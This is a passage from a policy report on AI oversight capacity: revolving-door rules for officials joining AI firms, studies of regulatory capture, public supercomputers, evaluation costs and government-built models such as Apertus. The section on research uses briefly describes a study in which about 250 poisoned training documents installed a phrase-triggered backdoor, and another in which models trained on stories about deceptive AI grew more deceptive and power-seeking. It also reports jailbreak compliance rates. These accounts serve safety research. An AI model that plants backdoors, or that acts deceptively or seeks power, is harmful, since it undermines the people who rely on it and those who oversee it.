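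The EU's Staff Regulations give its institutions broad power over former staff, including the temporary and contract staff on whom the AI Office relies. An institution can forbid a job that relates to the person's last three years of work and might conflict with the institution's interests. It can punish breaches with disciplinary action, including pension cuts. Institutions rarely forbid such jobs. In 2022, the European Ombudsman examined 100 of the Commission's decisions on staff moves and found only two refusals.

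### Moves from the British government to Anthropic

Rishi Sunak became a paid, part-time adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft in autumn 2025, about 14 months after he left office as prime minister. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Anthropic post notes that he had met the company once, at a round table in May 2023, and finds no reason to see the job as a reward. ACOBA was more concerned about influence, because governments were still debating how to regulate AI. Until two years after leaving office, he could not:

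- lobby the British government for Anthropic, or start any contact with it on the company's behalf
- advise on bids for government work or government contracts
- advise on anything except strategy, macroeconomics and geopolitics, and then only where this did not conflict with his time as prime minister

He also had to keep privileged information secret indefinitely, and he said he would give his pay to a charity he had founded with his wife. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Microsoft post set essentially the same conditions, although his government had dealt much more closely with Microsoft. He had announced a £2.5 billion investment by the company, which is also a major government supplier.

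Sunak's two-year restrictions began when he left office in July 2024 and expired in July 2026, less than a year after the jobs became public. As an MP, he remains subject to Parliament's separate ban on paid lobbying.

A ban on one person does little to stop a large company from lobbying. Sunak's former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, joined Anthropic's external affairs team in 2025. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) barred him from engaging with the British government on the company's behalf for two years after he left office. Anthropic had already hired someone else to deal with the government. Booth-Smith could still help the company develop its policies, provided he avoided those he had worked on at No 10.

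Departments have treated technical staff more lightly. James Lowe, the government's head of AI engineering, left on 1 December 2025 and joined Anthropic as a member of technical staff the next day. According to DSIT, he had to stay out of commercial discussions that could involve Anthropic while in government, keep privileged information secret and, for two years, check the rules before taking further jobs. The department imposed no waiting period or specific lobbying ban.

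That may be reasonable, because an engineer is less likely than a policy official to lobby. But DSIT (2026) imposed a one-year lobbying ban on its former head of AI incubation when he took an engineering job at the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, in April. The published entries include no reason for the difference and, more importantly, no information about what either man knew. A tester who had seen a competitor's unreleased model could be very useful to a new employer without speaking to a minister.

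### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, held several government roles in AI before he joined Anthropic. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists his work as the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, followed by a seat on the advisory board of what became UK AISI. In 2024 he led the review behind the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. In January 2025 he became the prime minister's adviser on carrying out the plan, and he stepped down that summer. Throughout this time he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science.

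Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that ARIA's chair intended to join Anthropic, according to a letter from the science minister (McDonald, 2026). In August the department agreed that he could remain chair if he stayed out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help it. On 2 September Anthropic announced his appointment as managing director of international affairs, a role leading its work with governments outside North America. He would be part of a policy and global affairs team of 70, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*.

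On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister that Matt Clifford's roles at ARIA and Anthropic created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked whether the government ever considered a conflict too serious for recusal, in which a person steps aside from particular decisions. Clifford decided on 6 September to resign from ARIA and announced it the next day. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that the Guardian described him as forced out, while he presented the decision as his own. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

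Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. For those two months the department added stricter terms, including a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic and fortnightly reports on how the safeguards were working. In the Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), committee chair Liam Byrne had asked the government to publish its original assessment. McDonald's reply to Onwurah described the safeguards but did not include the assessment or answer her question about the limits of recusal.

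Matt Clifford planned to chair ARIA while working for Anthropic. Recusal was a poor fit because ARIA already licensed Anthropic's technology and funded AI research that could matter to the company in less obvious ways. Its chair might learn which start-ups had promising results, and Anthropic buys start-ups. He would still know this if he stepped out of meetings about Anthropic. In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, the campaigner Tom Darling calls for a statutory cooling-off period for policymakers who join companies they were supposed to regulate. A one-year period starting when Clifford stopped advising the prime minister would not have stopped this appointment. The immediate problem was his plan to hold both jobs, which a rule against combining them would have prevented.

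### Recusal for people who come from industry

Governments that recruit from AI companies face the same conflict in reverse. A new US official should normally stay out of specific cases involving a former employer for a year, although the agency can authorise an exception. The period is two years if the employer made a special payment of more than $10,000 when the official left. US law also requires officials to step aside from matters affecting a company once they start negotiating a job there. This rule applies when the temptation to please a future employer is probably greatest, and the official loses no salary by following it.

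The conditions on Clifford's role as the prime minister's adviser show how complicated recusal can be for an investor. He could not make new investments in AI or related fields, had to stay out of public procurement decisions, and agreed to try to sell his stake in Faculty, an AI company, for no more than it was worth when he signed. For ten weeks after the role ended, he had to stay out of investment decisions at his venture capital firm. These conditions dealt with profits from inside information, and the published ones did not make him wait before taking a job at an AI company.

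A small testing team can lose much of its expertise through recusal. Suppose it has five specialists in cyberattacks, and two of them recently came from OpenAI. If both step aside whenever the team tests an OpenAI model, it loses 40% of its capacity for those tests. It might do better to let the two explain how the company's systems work and suggest tests, while colleagues with no ties to the company run the tests, judge the results and write the findings. This would not work if the two still held OpenAI shares.

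### Leniency and ambition

The prospect of a job in industry can make officials lenient, because they do not want to offend a future employer. It can also make them work harder, because companies want to hire people who have shown they are good at their work. Studies of other regulators have found both effects.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, brought between 1990 and 2007. Its measures of toughness included how much the agency recovered and whether it named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher, which supports the idea that they were showing off their skill. But it also found signs of leniency in parts of the sample, including among lawyers based in Washington.

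*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014), used published CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators. It found more movement in both directions when enforcement was intense. This is evidence against the idea that banks mainly hire regulators to reward leniency, because departures should then have risen when enforcement was weak. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi suggest that tougher and more complex rules make people who understand them more valuable. If so, regulators have an incentive to make rules more complicated than necessary. The study measured flows of workers, not individual decisions, so it cannot rule out favours to particular banks.

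*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) uses US patent office records to study individual decisions. Patent examiners decide which applications to grant, and some later join the firms that file them. These examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. Other researchers later cited these patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker inventions. This is the best evidence of the three for leniency, because it compares how the same examiners treated different firms.

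The results probably differ because the employers can see different things and want different things. A law firm wants someone who wins, and it can see when an SEC lawyer has won a difficult case. A firm that files patents benefits when an examiner grants them, and outsiders seldom notice a weak patent. AI testing has elements of both. Testers who want industry jobs should search harder for ways around a model's safeguards, because finding one shows skill and helps the company fix the problem. They are more likely to be lenient when deciding how serious a flaw is, whether to publish it, or whether to recommend a delay.

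A government could reduce leniency toward AI companies by making officials' judgments about them more visible inside the office. For instance, two people with no plans to join the company concerned could review each serious finding and record any change to its conclusion. This would be much less burdensome than delaying every official's next job.

*Closing the Revolving Door* (2022), by Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao, examined the American one-year lobbying ban, which applies to federal employees paid above a salary threshold. It found unusually many employees paid just below the threshold, which suggests that some had avoided raises that would have made the ban apply to them. In agencies with broad powers and frequent contact with high-paying industries, it estimated that about a third of regulators did this and gave up around 5% of their potential pay. Even a lobbying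 ban therefore seems to matter to officials, though they can sometimes avoid it.

In *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (2023), Raymond Fisman and colleagues studied American state legislatures that adopted cooling-off periods at different times. Fewer new candidates ran for office afterwards, and sitting legislators were less likely to leave. Politicians and AI researchers want different things from their careers, but these findings are a reason to take the effect on recruitment seriously. Neither study shows whether a ban led an agency to make better technical decisions.

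### What a ban costs a recruit

Suppose a researcher plans to spend three years in government and then take a $600,000 job at an AI company. A one-year ban forces her to take a $150,000 university job first. She loses $450,000, or $150,000 for each year she spent in government. If her government salary were $197,200 a year, the ban would reduce its effective value to $47,200. If she served only two years, she would lose $225,000 for each year of service, which is more than her salary.

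Other restrictions cost her much less:

| Restriction after leaving | Income in the first year | Total cost | Cost per year in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying ban only | $600,000 | $0 | $0 |
| No job at any AI company for a year | $150,000 | $450,000 | $150,000 |
| The same, on paid leave at her old salary with no other job | $197,200 | $402,800 | $134,267 |
| The same, with her old salary and the university job | $347,200 | $252,800 | $84,267 |
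| No job at any AI company for three months | $487,500 | $112,500 | $37,500 |
| No job for a year at a company whose models she tested, while another pays $500,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 | $33,333 |

Paid leave at a government salary barely helps an official who has to give up other work to get it. To fully replace the income that an official working at a university loses during the cooling-off period, the government would have to add $450,000 to her university salary. If CAISI had 30 testers who each stayed three years and then wanted to join AI companies, ten would leave each year. Compensating them fully would cost $4.5 million a year, or 30% of the centre's current funding. Paying them only their old salaries would cost about $2 million a year.

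A ban limited to companies whose models the tester examined looks much less burdensome, but a small office needs its testers to work on models from every leading developer. After three years, such a tester might have no large developer left to join. The office could assign each tester to only one or two companies, but they would then know less about the rest of the industry.

These calculations assume that the recruit certainly wants to join an AI company. If she thinks there is only an even chance that she will want to, the expected cost of the one-year ban halves to $75,000 for each year in government. The company might also pay her a large signing bonus to make up for the wait. That would help the government recruit her, but it would also weaken the ban, since she could still expect to gain by pleasing the company.

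### What the government can know afterwards

Cooling-off periods limit one way in which a company can influence people who already have access to models, skilled people or computing power, but they do not give a government that access. A strict ban can deepen a government's dependence on companies by discouraging specialists who could check the companies' claims from joining government.

A cooling-off period could improve government testers' access to unreleased models, because a company may hesitate to show one to someone who could join a competitor next month. Secrecy agreements help, but it is hard to prove that a former tester used one company's idea at another. Even a short delay offers some protection. If half of what a tester knows becomes obsolete each year, about 84% is still current after three months and 50% after a year. Three months is enough to protect plans for a model about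 to be released, but not a training method that a competitor could use for years.

The case for a job ban is strongest for the few people who decide whether a particular company's model is safe enough, or who work inside that company as examiners. The government could afford to give them a few months of paid leave, and the companies would have a reason to support it. For most other technical staff, early recusal and a lobbying ban would address the more obvious conflicts without making them give up several years' government pay.

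## Publicly owned computing power

Even well-paid testers with no conflicts of interest need computing power. Several governments now own or fund large computers for AI research, partly so that universities, small companies and public bodies do not have to rent them from the technology industry. These computers can let testers do some kinds of work without relying on AI companies, but they help very little with testing a closed model.

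### What testers need the machines for

Running an open-weight model takes more hardware than most offices own. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Each chip in Britain's main public supercomputer has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so just storing the model would take at least 11 chips.

Tests of AI agents must also be repeated, because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If an agent succeeds at an attack one time in 20, a tester who runs ten attempts has a 60% chance of never seeing it succeed. With fifty attempts, that chance falls to 8%.

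Interpretability researchers have to run a model themselves to record its internal activity. Other researchers train small models to learn how a change in the training data alters behaviour. A standard estimate is that training takes six computing operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² operations. A chip that managed 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 14,000 hours to do this.

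Public machines cannot do any of this for a closed model. Testers can use their own computers to host the software an agent attacks, such as a simulated corporate network, but the agent still runs on the AI company's machines.

That would change if a developer gave the government a copy of the parameters. Even then, a shared research computer might be the wrong place to keep them. Simon McIntosh-Smith, director of the centre that runs Britain's largest public machine, said on the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's podcast, *Node to Node*, that people now discover software flaws that could let intruders into a supercomputer almost every week. A developer could reasonably refuse to put its most valuable secret on a machine with thousands of users.

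### The programmes in late 2026

Public programmes allocate computing time in GPU hours. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most AI work, and a GPU hour is one chip working for one hour.

| Programme | Machines | Who can use it | Time for government testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Research Resource | Isambard-AI (5,448 Nvidia chips) and Zenith (AMD chips) | UK researchers, companies and public bodies | "Priority access" for UK AISI, with no published share |
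| US National AI Research Resource | Federal supercomputers and cloud credits from companies | US researchers and teachers | No reserved share announced |
| EuroHPC AI factories | Supercomputers in many countries, including Jupiter in Germany (about 24,000 Nvidia chips) | European researchers, start-ups and other companies | No reserved share announced for the EU AI Office |
| California's CalCompute | None yet | Still to be settled | Still to be settled |

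Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, opened in July 2025 at a cost of £225 million, according to the university's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. In October 2026, Zenith, at Cambridge, replaced an older machine that used Intel chips. In April the AI minister told Parliament that the government would invest up to £2 billion in public computing by 2030, according to Hansard. The money is meant to pay for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh and a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource.

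If every chip in Isambard-AI ran constantly, the machine would supply about 48 million GPU hours a year. According to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard AI Project Description*, the grant covers hardware, electricity and staff for five years of operation. If the £225 million is the whole grant, a GPU hour at full use costs the public about 94p, or $1.26. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, puts the commercial rate for a similar Nvidia chip at $2.50. The public machine is cheaper only if it stays busy, because its cost per GPU hour would double at half use.

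The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is mainly a way of sharing machines that other organisations own. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. In September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to coordinate the suppliers and run the application portal. The award is worth $35 million over five years, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026). In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on the whole resource over six years. Congress has not passed a law establishing the programme, though MeriTalk reports that senators from both parties have reintroduced a bill to do so.

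The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and national governments buy supercomputers together, had chosen 19 sites for AI factories by October 2025. Each site has a supercomputer and offers technical help to users. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* puts investment in the first seven at €10 billion, apparently the largest public investment in AI in the world. Start-ups and small companies can apply for free computing time, including up to 50,000 GPU hours through a "fast lane". These rules favour businesses that want to build products rather than check those of others.

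California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI signed in September 2025, provided for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the University of California would host if possible. The consortium's plan is due by 1 January 2027, and the work depends on funding from the legislature.

### Who gets time in Britain

The simplest way for a tester to get time on Britain's supercomputers offers up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, equivalent to running four or five chips continuously. Under the rules in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, staff from the national research funding agency and the business and science department sort applications into three tiers. They award time to the top tier first and use a partial lottery where necessary, with priority for people who have not used the machines before. Successful applicants can expect to start about a month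 after applying.

A month is too long for anyone who wants to test a model around its release. Private testing companies must also share the cost. For a feasibility study, the computing award can cover at most 70% of a small company's project costs and 50% of a large one's.

Larger awards are harder to get for safety work. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes a route for projects that need between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours. The route's priority areas include nuclear fusion, medical research and quantum technologies. They do not include AI safety, although "AI-driven research" might cover some of it. The call for applications closed in July 2026. Start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund can receive up to 1 million GPU hours each, according to University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.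 If ten of them used their full allocation in one year, they would take about a fifth of Isambard-AI's capacity.

UK AISI has "priority" access to Isambard-AI, whose grant lists research on the risks of frontier AI among its purposes and names the institute's predecessor as a user. Priority could mean a guaranteed share of computing time or only an earlier place in the queue, and the difference would matter if ministers wanted to give start-ups more time. Reserving 2% of Isambard-AI would give testers about 950,000 GPU hours a year, enough for 68 training runs of the 13-billion-parameter model described above.

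McIntosh-Smith said in the summer of 2026 that the machine was always full and that applicants had requested far more hours than it could supply in every call for applications. The university counts about 1,000 projects and over 4,000 users in the first year, but does not report the ratio of hours requested to hours awarded. Oversubscription is also weak evidence of how much more capacity the government should buy, because people request more computing time when it is free.

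### What researchers have done with it

UK AISI uses Isambard-AI for everything from daily coding to large training runs, according to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026*.

In the first, UK AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI research institute, to find out how easily someone could sabotage a model by planting documents in its training data. They trained models of different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters, on data that included malicious documents. At every size, about 250 of these documents were enough to install a backdoor, a hidden weakness triggered by a particular phrase. Researchers had expected larger models to need proportionally more documents.

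In the second study, Geodesic Research, working with UK AISI, tested whether stories about dangerous AI make models behave badly. It trained models from scratch on invented news, research articles and fiction about AI. Models that read about deceptive AI became more deceptive and power-seeking, and models that read about helpful AI became less so. Positive material had a strong effect even when it made up only 0.1% of the training data.

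Both experiments required control over the training data, so nobody could have learned the results by prompting a finished product. The government can use the results to decide what to ask a developer about its data. But the models were far smaller than frontier models, and only the developers can check whether the findings hold at full scale. Anthropic's part in the first study also shows that researchers with public computers may still want a company as a partner.

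Safety is a small part of what the machine is used for. Of ten projects the university chose to describe after the first year, two concerned AI security. The others included a blood test for dementia and cameras that spot illness in dairy cows. The projects needed anywhere from under 400 GPU hours, for a map of air pollution, to more than half a million, for language models that handle Welsh and other British languages. The university picked these projects to show the machine's value, so they are weak evidence of how a typical award turned out.

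There is less evidence from the United States. NSF counts over 800 research projects in the NAIRR pilot, but that number does not show how many of them tested AI systems or whether anyone in government used the findings.

### The price of one evaluation

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that the cost of testing AI agents on one set of coding problems ranged from 8 cents to $32 per problem, depending on the model and the software around it.

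How long testers let an agent work also affects what they see. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could reliably do hacking tasks that take a person 40 minutes, and raising the budget to 50 million extended this to tasks that take about four hours. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

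Suppose a government tests a model's hacking ability on 100 tasks, with ten attempts at each and an average of 10 million tokens per attempt. An agent sends its earlier work back to the model at every step, so most of those tokens are repeated input, which companies sell at a discount. Assume 96% are repeated input, 3% are new input and 1% are output. The output share is close to what *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) measured for shopping agents.

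For Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, *TraceBench* (2026) lists prices of $0.50, $5 and $25 per million tokens for these three types. At these prices, one attempt costs $4.80 + $1.50 + $2.50 = $8.80, and all 1,000 attempts cost $8,800.

The government could run the same test on an open-weight model using a public machine. If eight GPUs can handle 20 attempts at once and each attempt takes two hours, the test takes 100 hours, or 800 GPU hours.

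| How the government runs the 1,000 attempts | Cost |
|---|---|
| Closed model at Claude Opus 4.6 prices | $8,800 |
| The same, with no discount for repeated input | $52,000 |
| Open-weight model through a company, at MiniMax M2.7 prices | $780 |
| Open-weight model on rented chips at $2.50 an hour | $2,000 |
| Open-weight model on Isambard-AI at $1.26 an hour | $1,000 |

On these assumptions, buying access to the open-weight model from a company is slightly cheaper than using Isambard-AI. A more efficient set-up on Isambard-AI could reverse that, but price is a weak reason to own a public machine. The better reasons are that no company sees the test questions and that testers can examine the model's internal activity or train it further.

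Testers can lose some of this privacy if they use a company's model to grade the answers. The shopping-agent study ran its open-weight models on its own hardware, but still paid an average of $94 for every 160 trials to use other models as simulated customers and judges. A government that wanted to keep its questions secret would also have to run those models itself.

Testing costs rise quickly as agents improve. UK AISI found that the newest models kept performing better when it gave them more than 100 million tokens. At an average of 100 million tokens per attempt, the closed-model test would cost $88,000. Testing ten models a year with three software set-ups each would cost $2.6 million, about 3% of UK AISI's budget but 18% of CAISI's. Tasks that take a person a week may need billions of tokens. At a billion tokens per attempt, the same yearly programme would cost $26 million, more than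 CAISI's budget, unless token prices fell.

Staff cost more than computing in a modest evaluation. If a specialist on CAISI's top advertised salary needed a week to write and check each of the 100 tasks, the salary bill would be about $400,000, 45 times the cost of the first closed-model test. But the office can reuse the tasks and must pay for computing every time, so computing could become the larger expense in a programme that tests many models over a long period.

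Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs covering nine models. The Hugging Face article estimates that repeating each test eight times would raise the bill to about $320,000. It reports that testers can cut some sets of simple questions by a factor of 100 or more and still rank models in nearly the same order, but can cut agent tests by a factor of only two to three and a half. Besides a ranking, a government needs to know whether the best model can do something dangerous, and the tasks that testers drop to save money may be the ones that would show it.

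### Chips, credits and who controls the next machine

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, objected to the American plan before it began. In *Democratize AI?* (2021), written with the think tank Data & Society, it argued that a national resource would probably license its infrastructure from the biggest cloud companies, which would strengthen the firms whose dominance it was meant to reduce.

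In the United States, the NAIRR pilot linked researchers with companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). At its launch, Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on subjects that included AI safety and evaluations. A donor decides how much to give, which products the credits buy and when they run out. Someone who uses OpenAI's credits to test OpenAI's models depends on the company for both the model and the means of testing it. No donor seems to have publicly cut off an unwelcome project, but researchers who need more credits may avoid proposing projects that a donor would dislike.

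Privacy International argues that when companies sell AI to governments very cheaply, smaller competitors cannot afford to match the price and agencies find it harder to switch later. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, offered their services to US agencies for as little as $1. Cloud credits can have a similar effect, because a laboratory that builds its software around one company's cloud has to rebuild it to switch providers.

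Public money still goes to large technology companies when governments own the computers. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* values each of the machine's Nvidia chips at about £25,000, so together they are worth around £136 million, or 60% of the machine's cost. Nvidia has also invested in the AI developer OpenAI and agreed to invest in another, Anthropic.

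But Nvidia has no say over individual experiments once it has sold the chips. The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, and public officials decide who uses it. UK AISI could therefore publish a damaging result about an open-weight model without having to ask a supplier for more computing time. AI Now is right about where the money goes, but it matters more to a tester who can stop the work, and public ownership protects against interference much better than donated credits do.

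Suppliers regain their influence when the government needs a new machine. The Isambard-AI grant ends in December 2029, with a possible one-year extension. ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* notes that building future machines as quickly will require reliable access to Nvidia's newest chips. The US government could restrict that access. In January 2025 it published a rule limiting exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, then withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. The rule exempted Britain and other close allies, but a later rule might not.

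Using several suppliers gives a government some protection. Britain has bought chips from Nvidia, Intel and AMD, though all three are American, and Nvidia and AMD rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Researchers may also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips before it runs well on AMD's. In June 2026 a minister said that Britain chooses suppliers for value, security and performance rather than nationality (UK Parliament, 2026). This policy lets Britain keep buying the best chips but does not create a domestic alternative.

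Britain is also starting to supplement its own machines with cloud computing. *AI Research Resource* (2025), the programme's official page, added a call for cloud access in July 2026. A company that runs the data centre can suspend an account or withdraw a service, which it cannot do with Britain's own machine in Bristol. The government could limit this risk by using the cloud for ordinary research and running sensitive tests on its own machines. When it has to rent computing power, it could insist on a contract that bars the company from inspecting the tests and requires it to give long notice before ending the service.

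## Governments training their own models

A government with a large public computer could also train its own model. Some advocates want a public frontier model, as capable as the companies' best, so that the state could use and study advanced AI without relying on those companies. A smaller model would cost far less. It could translate documents or answer residents' questions, and the people who built it would learn how training works. Safety researchers often need only small experimental models, which they train to study one danger and never offer to the public.

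### What training teaches

A team that has trained a model has made decisions about data, training and safeguards and watched some of them go wrong, while people who test a finished model see the results of someone else's decisions. The team also knows what records a developer is likely to have, such as saved copies of the model from earlier in training, lists of the data used at each stage, and logs of failed runs. Knowing which records are likely to exist helps a regulator write demands for information. Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies that a regulator can learn something from a company's silence only if it knows what the company could have shown.

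A government that built a public frontier model would also learn which abilities appear only in the largest models and how hard such a model is to protect from theft. It would learn neither from building a smaller model, though the builders would face many of the same practical problems. Experimental models are best for establishing causes, because researchers can train two that differ in one respect and compare them, which they cannot do with a company's finished product.

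### Switzerland's Apertus

Apertus is the best-documented public model. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) lists three leaders, a core team of 17, 12 advisers and about 70 other contributors. Together they roughly match the number of technical staff at UK AISI, though many of them probably worked on Apertus only part of the time.

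The team trained both models on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. It used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia chips in Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. Training the larger model took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations and 6 million GPU hours, not counting failures and downtime.

The record of what went wrong is especially useful to a government that wants to understand developers. Slow file storage and a bug in the chips' driver software made training speed vary widely, and a bug in the Linux operating system crashed some machines. Something failed every few hours, so the team saved a copy of the model every 250 steps. Late in the run, the team switched to a less precise number format, which made training 26% faster. About 300 billion tokens later, the model's error jumped, and the team had to return to an earlier copy and the old format.

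Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of training, which noticeably improves its performance. The larger Apertus model improved much less than expected at this stage. The team suspects that its adjustments had been too small throughout training, but its schedule left no time to check. Officials who had dealt with a problem like this would find it easier to believe a company that said it could not explain its own model, and they might know which experiment to ask for.

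Apertus also gives regulators evidence about what developers can do. Models ordinarily learn to predict every token in their training text. The Swiss team excluded about 2% of tokens from this prediction task so that the model could not easily memorize long passages. This worked even for passages that appeared 128 times in the data, and it had little effect on performance. The team also left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their text. If a developer claimed that either measure was impractical, a regulator could point to a working 70-billion-parameter model that used both. The developer could still argue that the measures would have greater drawbacks in a frontier model.

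Governments can learn less from Apertus about preventing misuse. The team did not try to make it resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, because anyone who has the parameters can train the safeguards away. In a standard test, the larger Apertus model complied with about 10% of direct requests for harmful help and 36% of requests that used jailbreaks. Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.3 complied with about 25% and 42%, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with about 13% and 10%. Companies that sell closed models also protect them with filters, monitoring and account bans, and a team that gives its model away gets no practice with those.

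The Swiss published the model's parameters, intermediate copies of the model, the training code, and the tools to recreate the data. They also added artificial documents to the data so that other researchers could study memorisation and sabotage. They still depended partly on companies, buying chips from Nvidia, building on its free training software, and adapting the French company Mistral's system for splitting text into tokens. But neither company can take back software it has already released.

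Apertus had a mixed first year. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports more than four million downloads and at least 70 outside uses. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate official documents, including sensitive ones from its migration office. Petersen's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* reports that Current AI, an organisation that promotes open AI, built a chatbot on Apertus in seven weeks. But some early users called Apertus unusable. A Zurich agency tested it for answering residents' questions but has not used it for clients, because its answers too often went beyond the sources it was given. An engineer at a firm that uses Apertus estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models.

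Version 1.5 of Apertus, released in July 2026, can process images and audio and is better at reasoning. The team plans version 2.0 for 2027. One of the project's leaders told CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". EPFL's *Apertus* describes the model as a way to strengthen AI expertise. The project has probably done that, but the experts work at universities and a computing centre, so a Swiss official who had to judge a company's model would still need to hire or consult them.

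### The US national laboratories and Singapore

The US Department of Energy's national laboratories have some of the world's largest public computers and thousands of scientists, many with security clearances. Researchers at Argonne, near Chicago, have been developing AuroraGPT, a family of models for scientific work. Intel, which made the chips for Argonne's Aurora supercomputer, spoke in 2023 of a model with a trillion parameters. Argonne's researchers later described early models with around 7 billion.

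The US Department of Energy's national laboratories increasingly work with AI companies. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the department to build a national platform for AI in science, the Genesis Mission. The following month 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed agreements to take part. These partnerships give the laboratories better models sooner than they could build them, but government scientists get less practice in training large models.

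A smaller project shows what the laboratories can contribute. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, worked with Anthropic on a classifier that sorts dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In early tests, announced in August 2025, it was right 96% of the time. The government contributed its knowledge of which questions were dangerous, and Anthropic would use the classifier to check its users' conversations. Officials learned how to build one kind of safeguard, but they still depend on Anthropic to find out how well it works in daily use.

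Singapore first trained its own models, then switched to adapting models from other developers. Its SEA-LION project, which serves the languages of Southeast Asia, trained its first models from scratch in 2023, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Later versions were built on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, and one on Apertus, a fully open model. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that the team chose Apertus because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model. He also said that developers of fully open models cannot use some data, which makes their models less capable. Singapore can still adapt and test models in its own languages, but it relies on others for most of the original training.

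### How large a model a public computer could train

The computing that goes into a training run is:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Each of Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips has a theoretical peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. If the training software achieved 40% of that speed (40% utilisation), a 90-day run (7.776 million seconds) would provide 5,448 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the threshold at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk.

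The Swiss experience suggests that this calculation is optimistic. Alps has the same type of chip as Isambard-AI, and Apertus's operations and GPU hours imply utilisation of about 32%. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the run would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, including delays and failures. Isambard-AI has a third more chips, so at the Swiss rate it would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, a little over half the calculated figure.

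The largest training run listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Other frontier models may have needed much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations. A reply points out that this covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest could have used more.

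| Training run | Operations | Time on all of Isambard-AI at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 36 days |
| The 90-day run calculated above | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 90 days |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 18 months |
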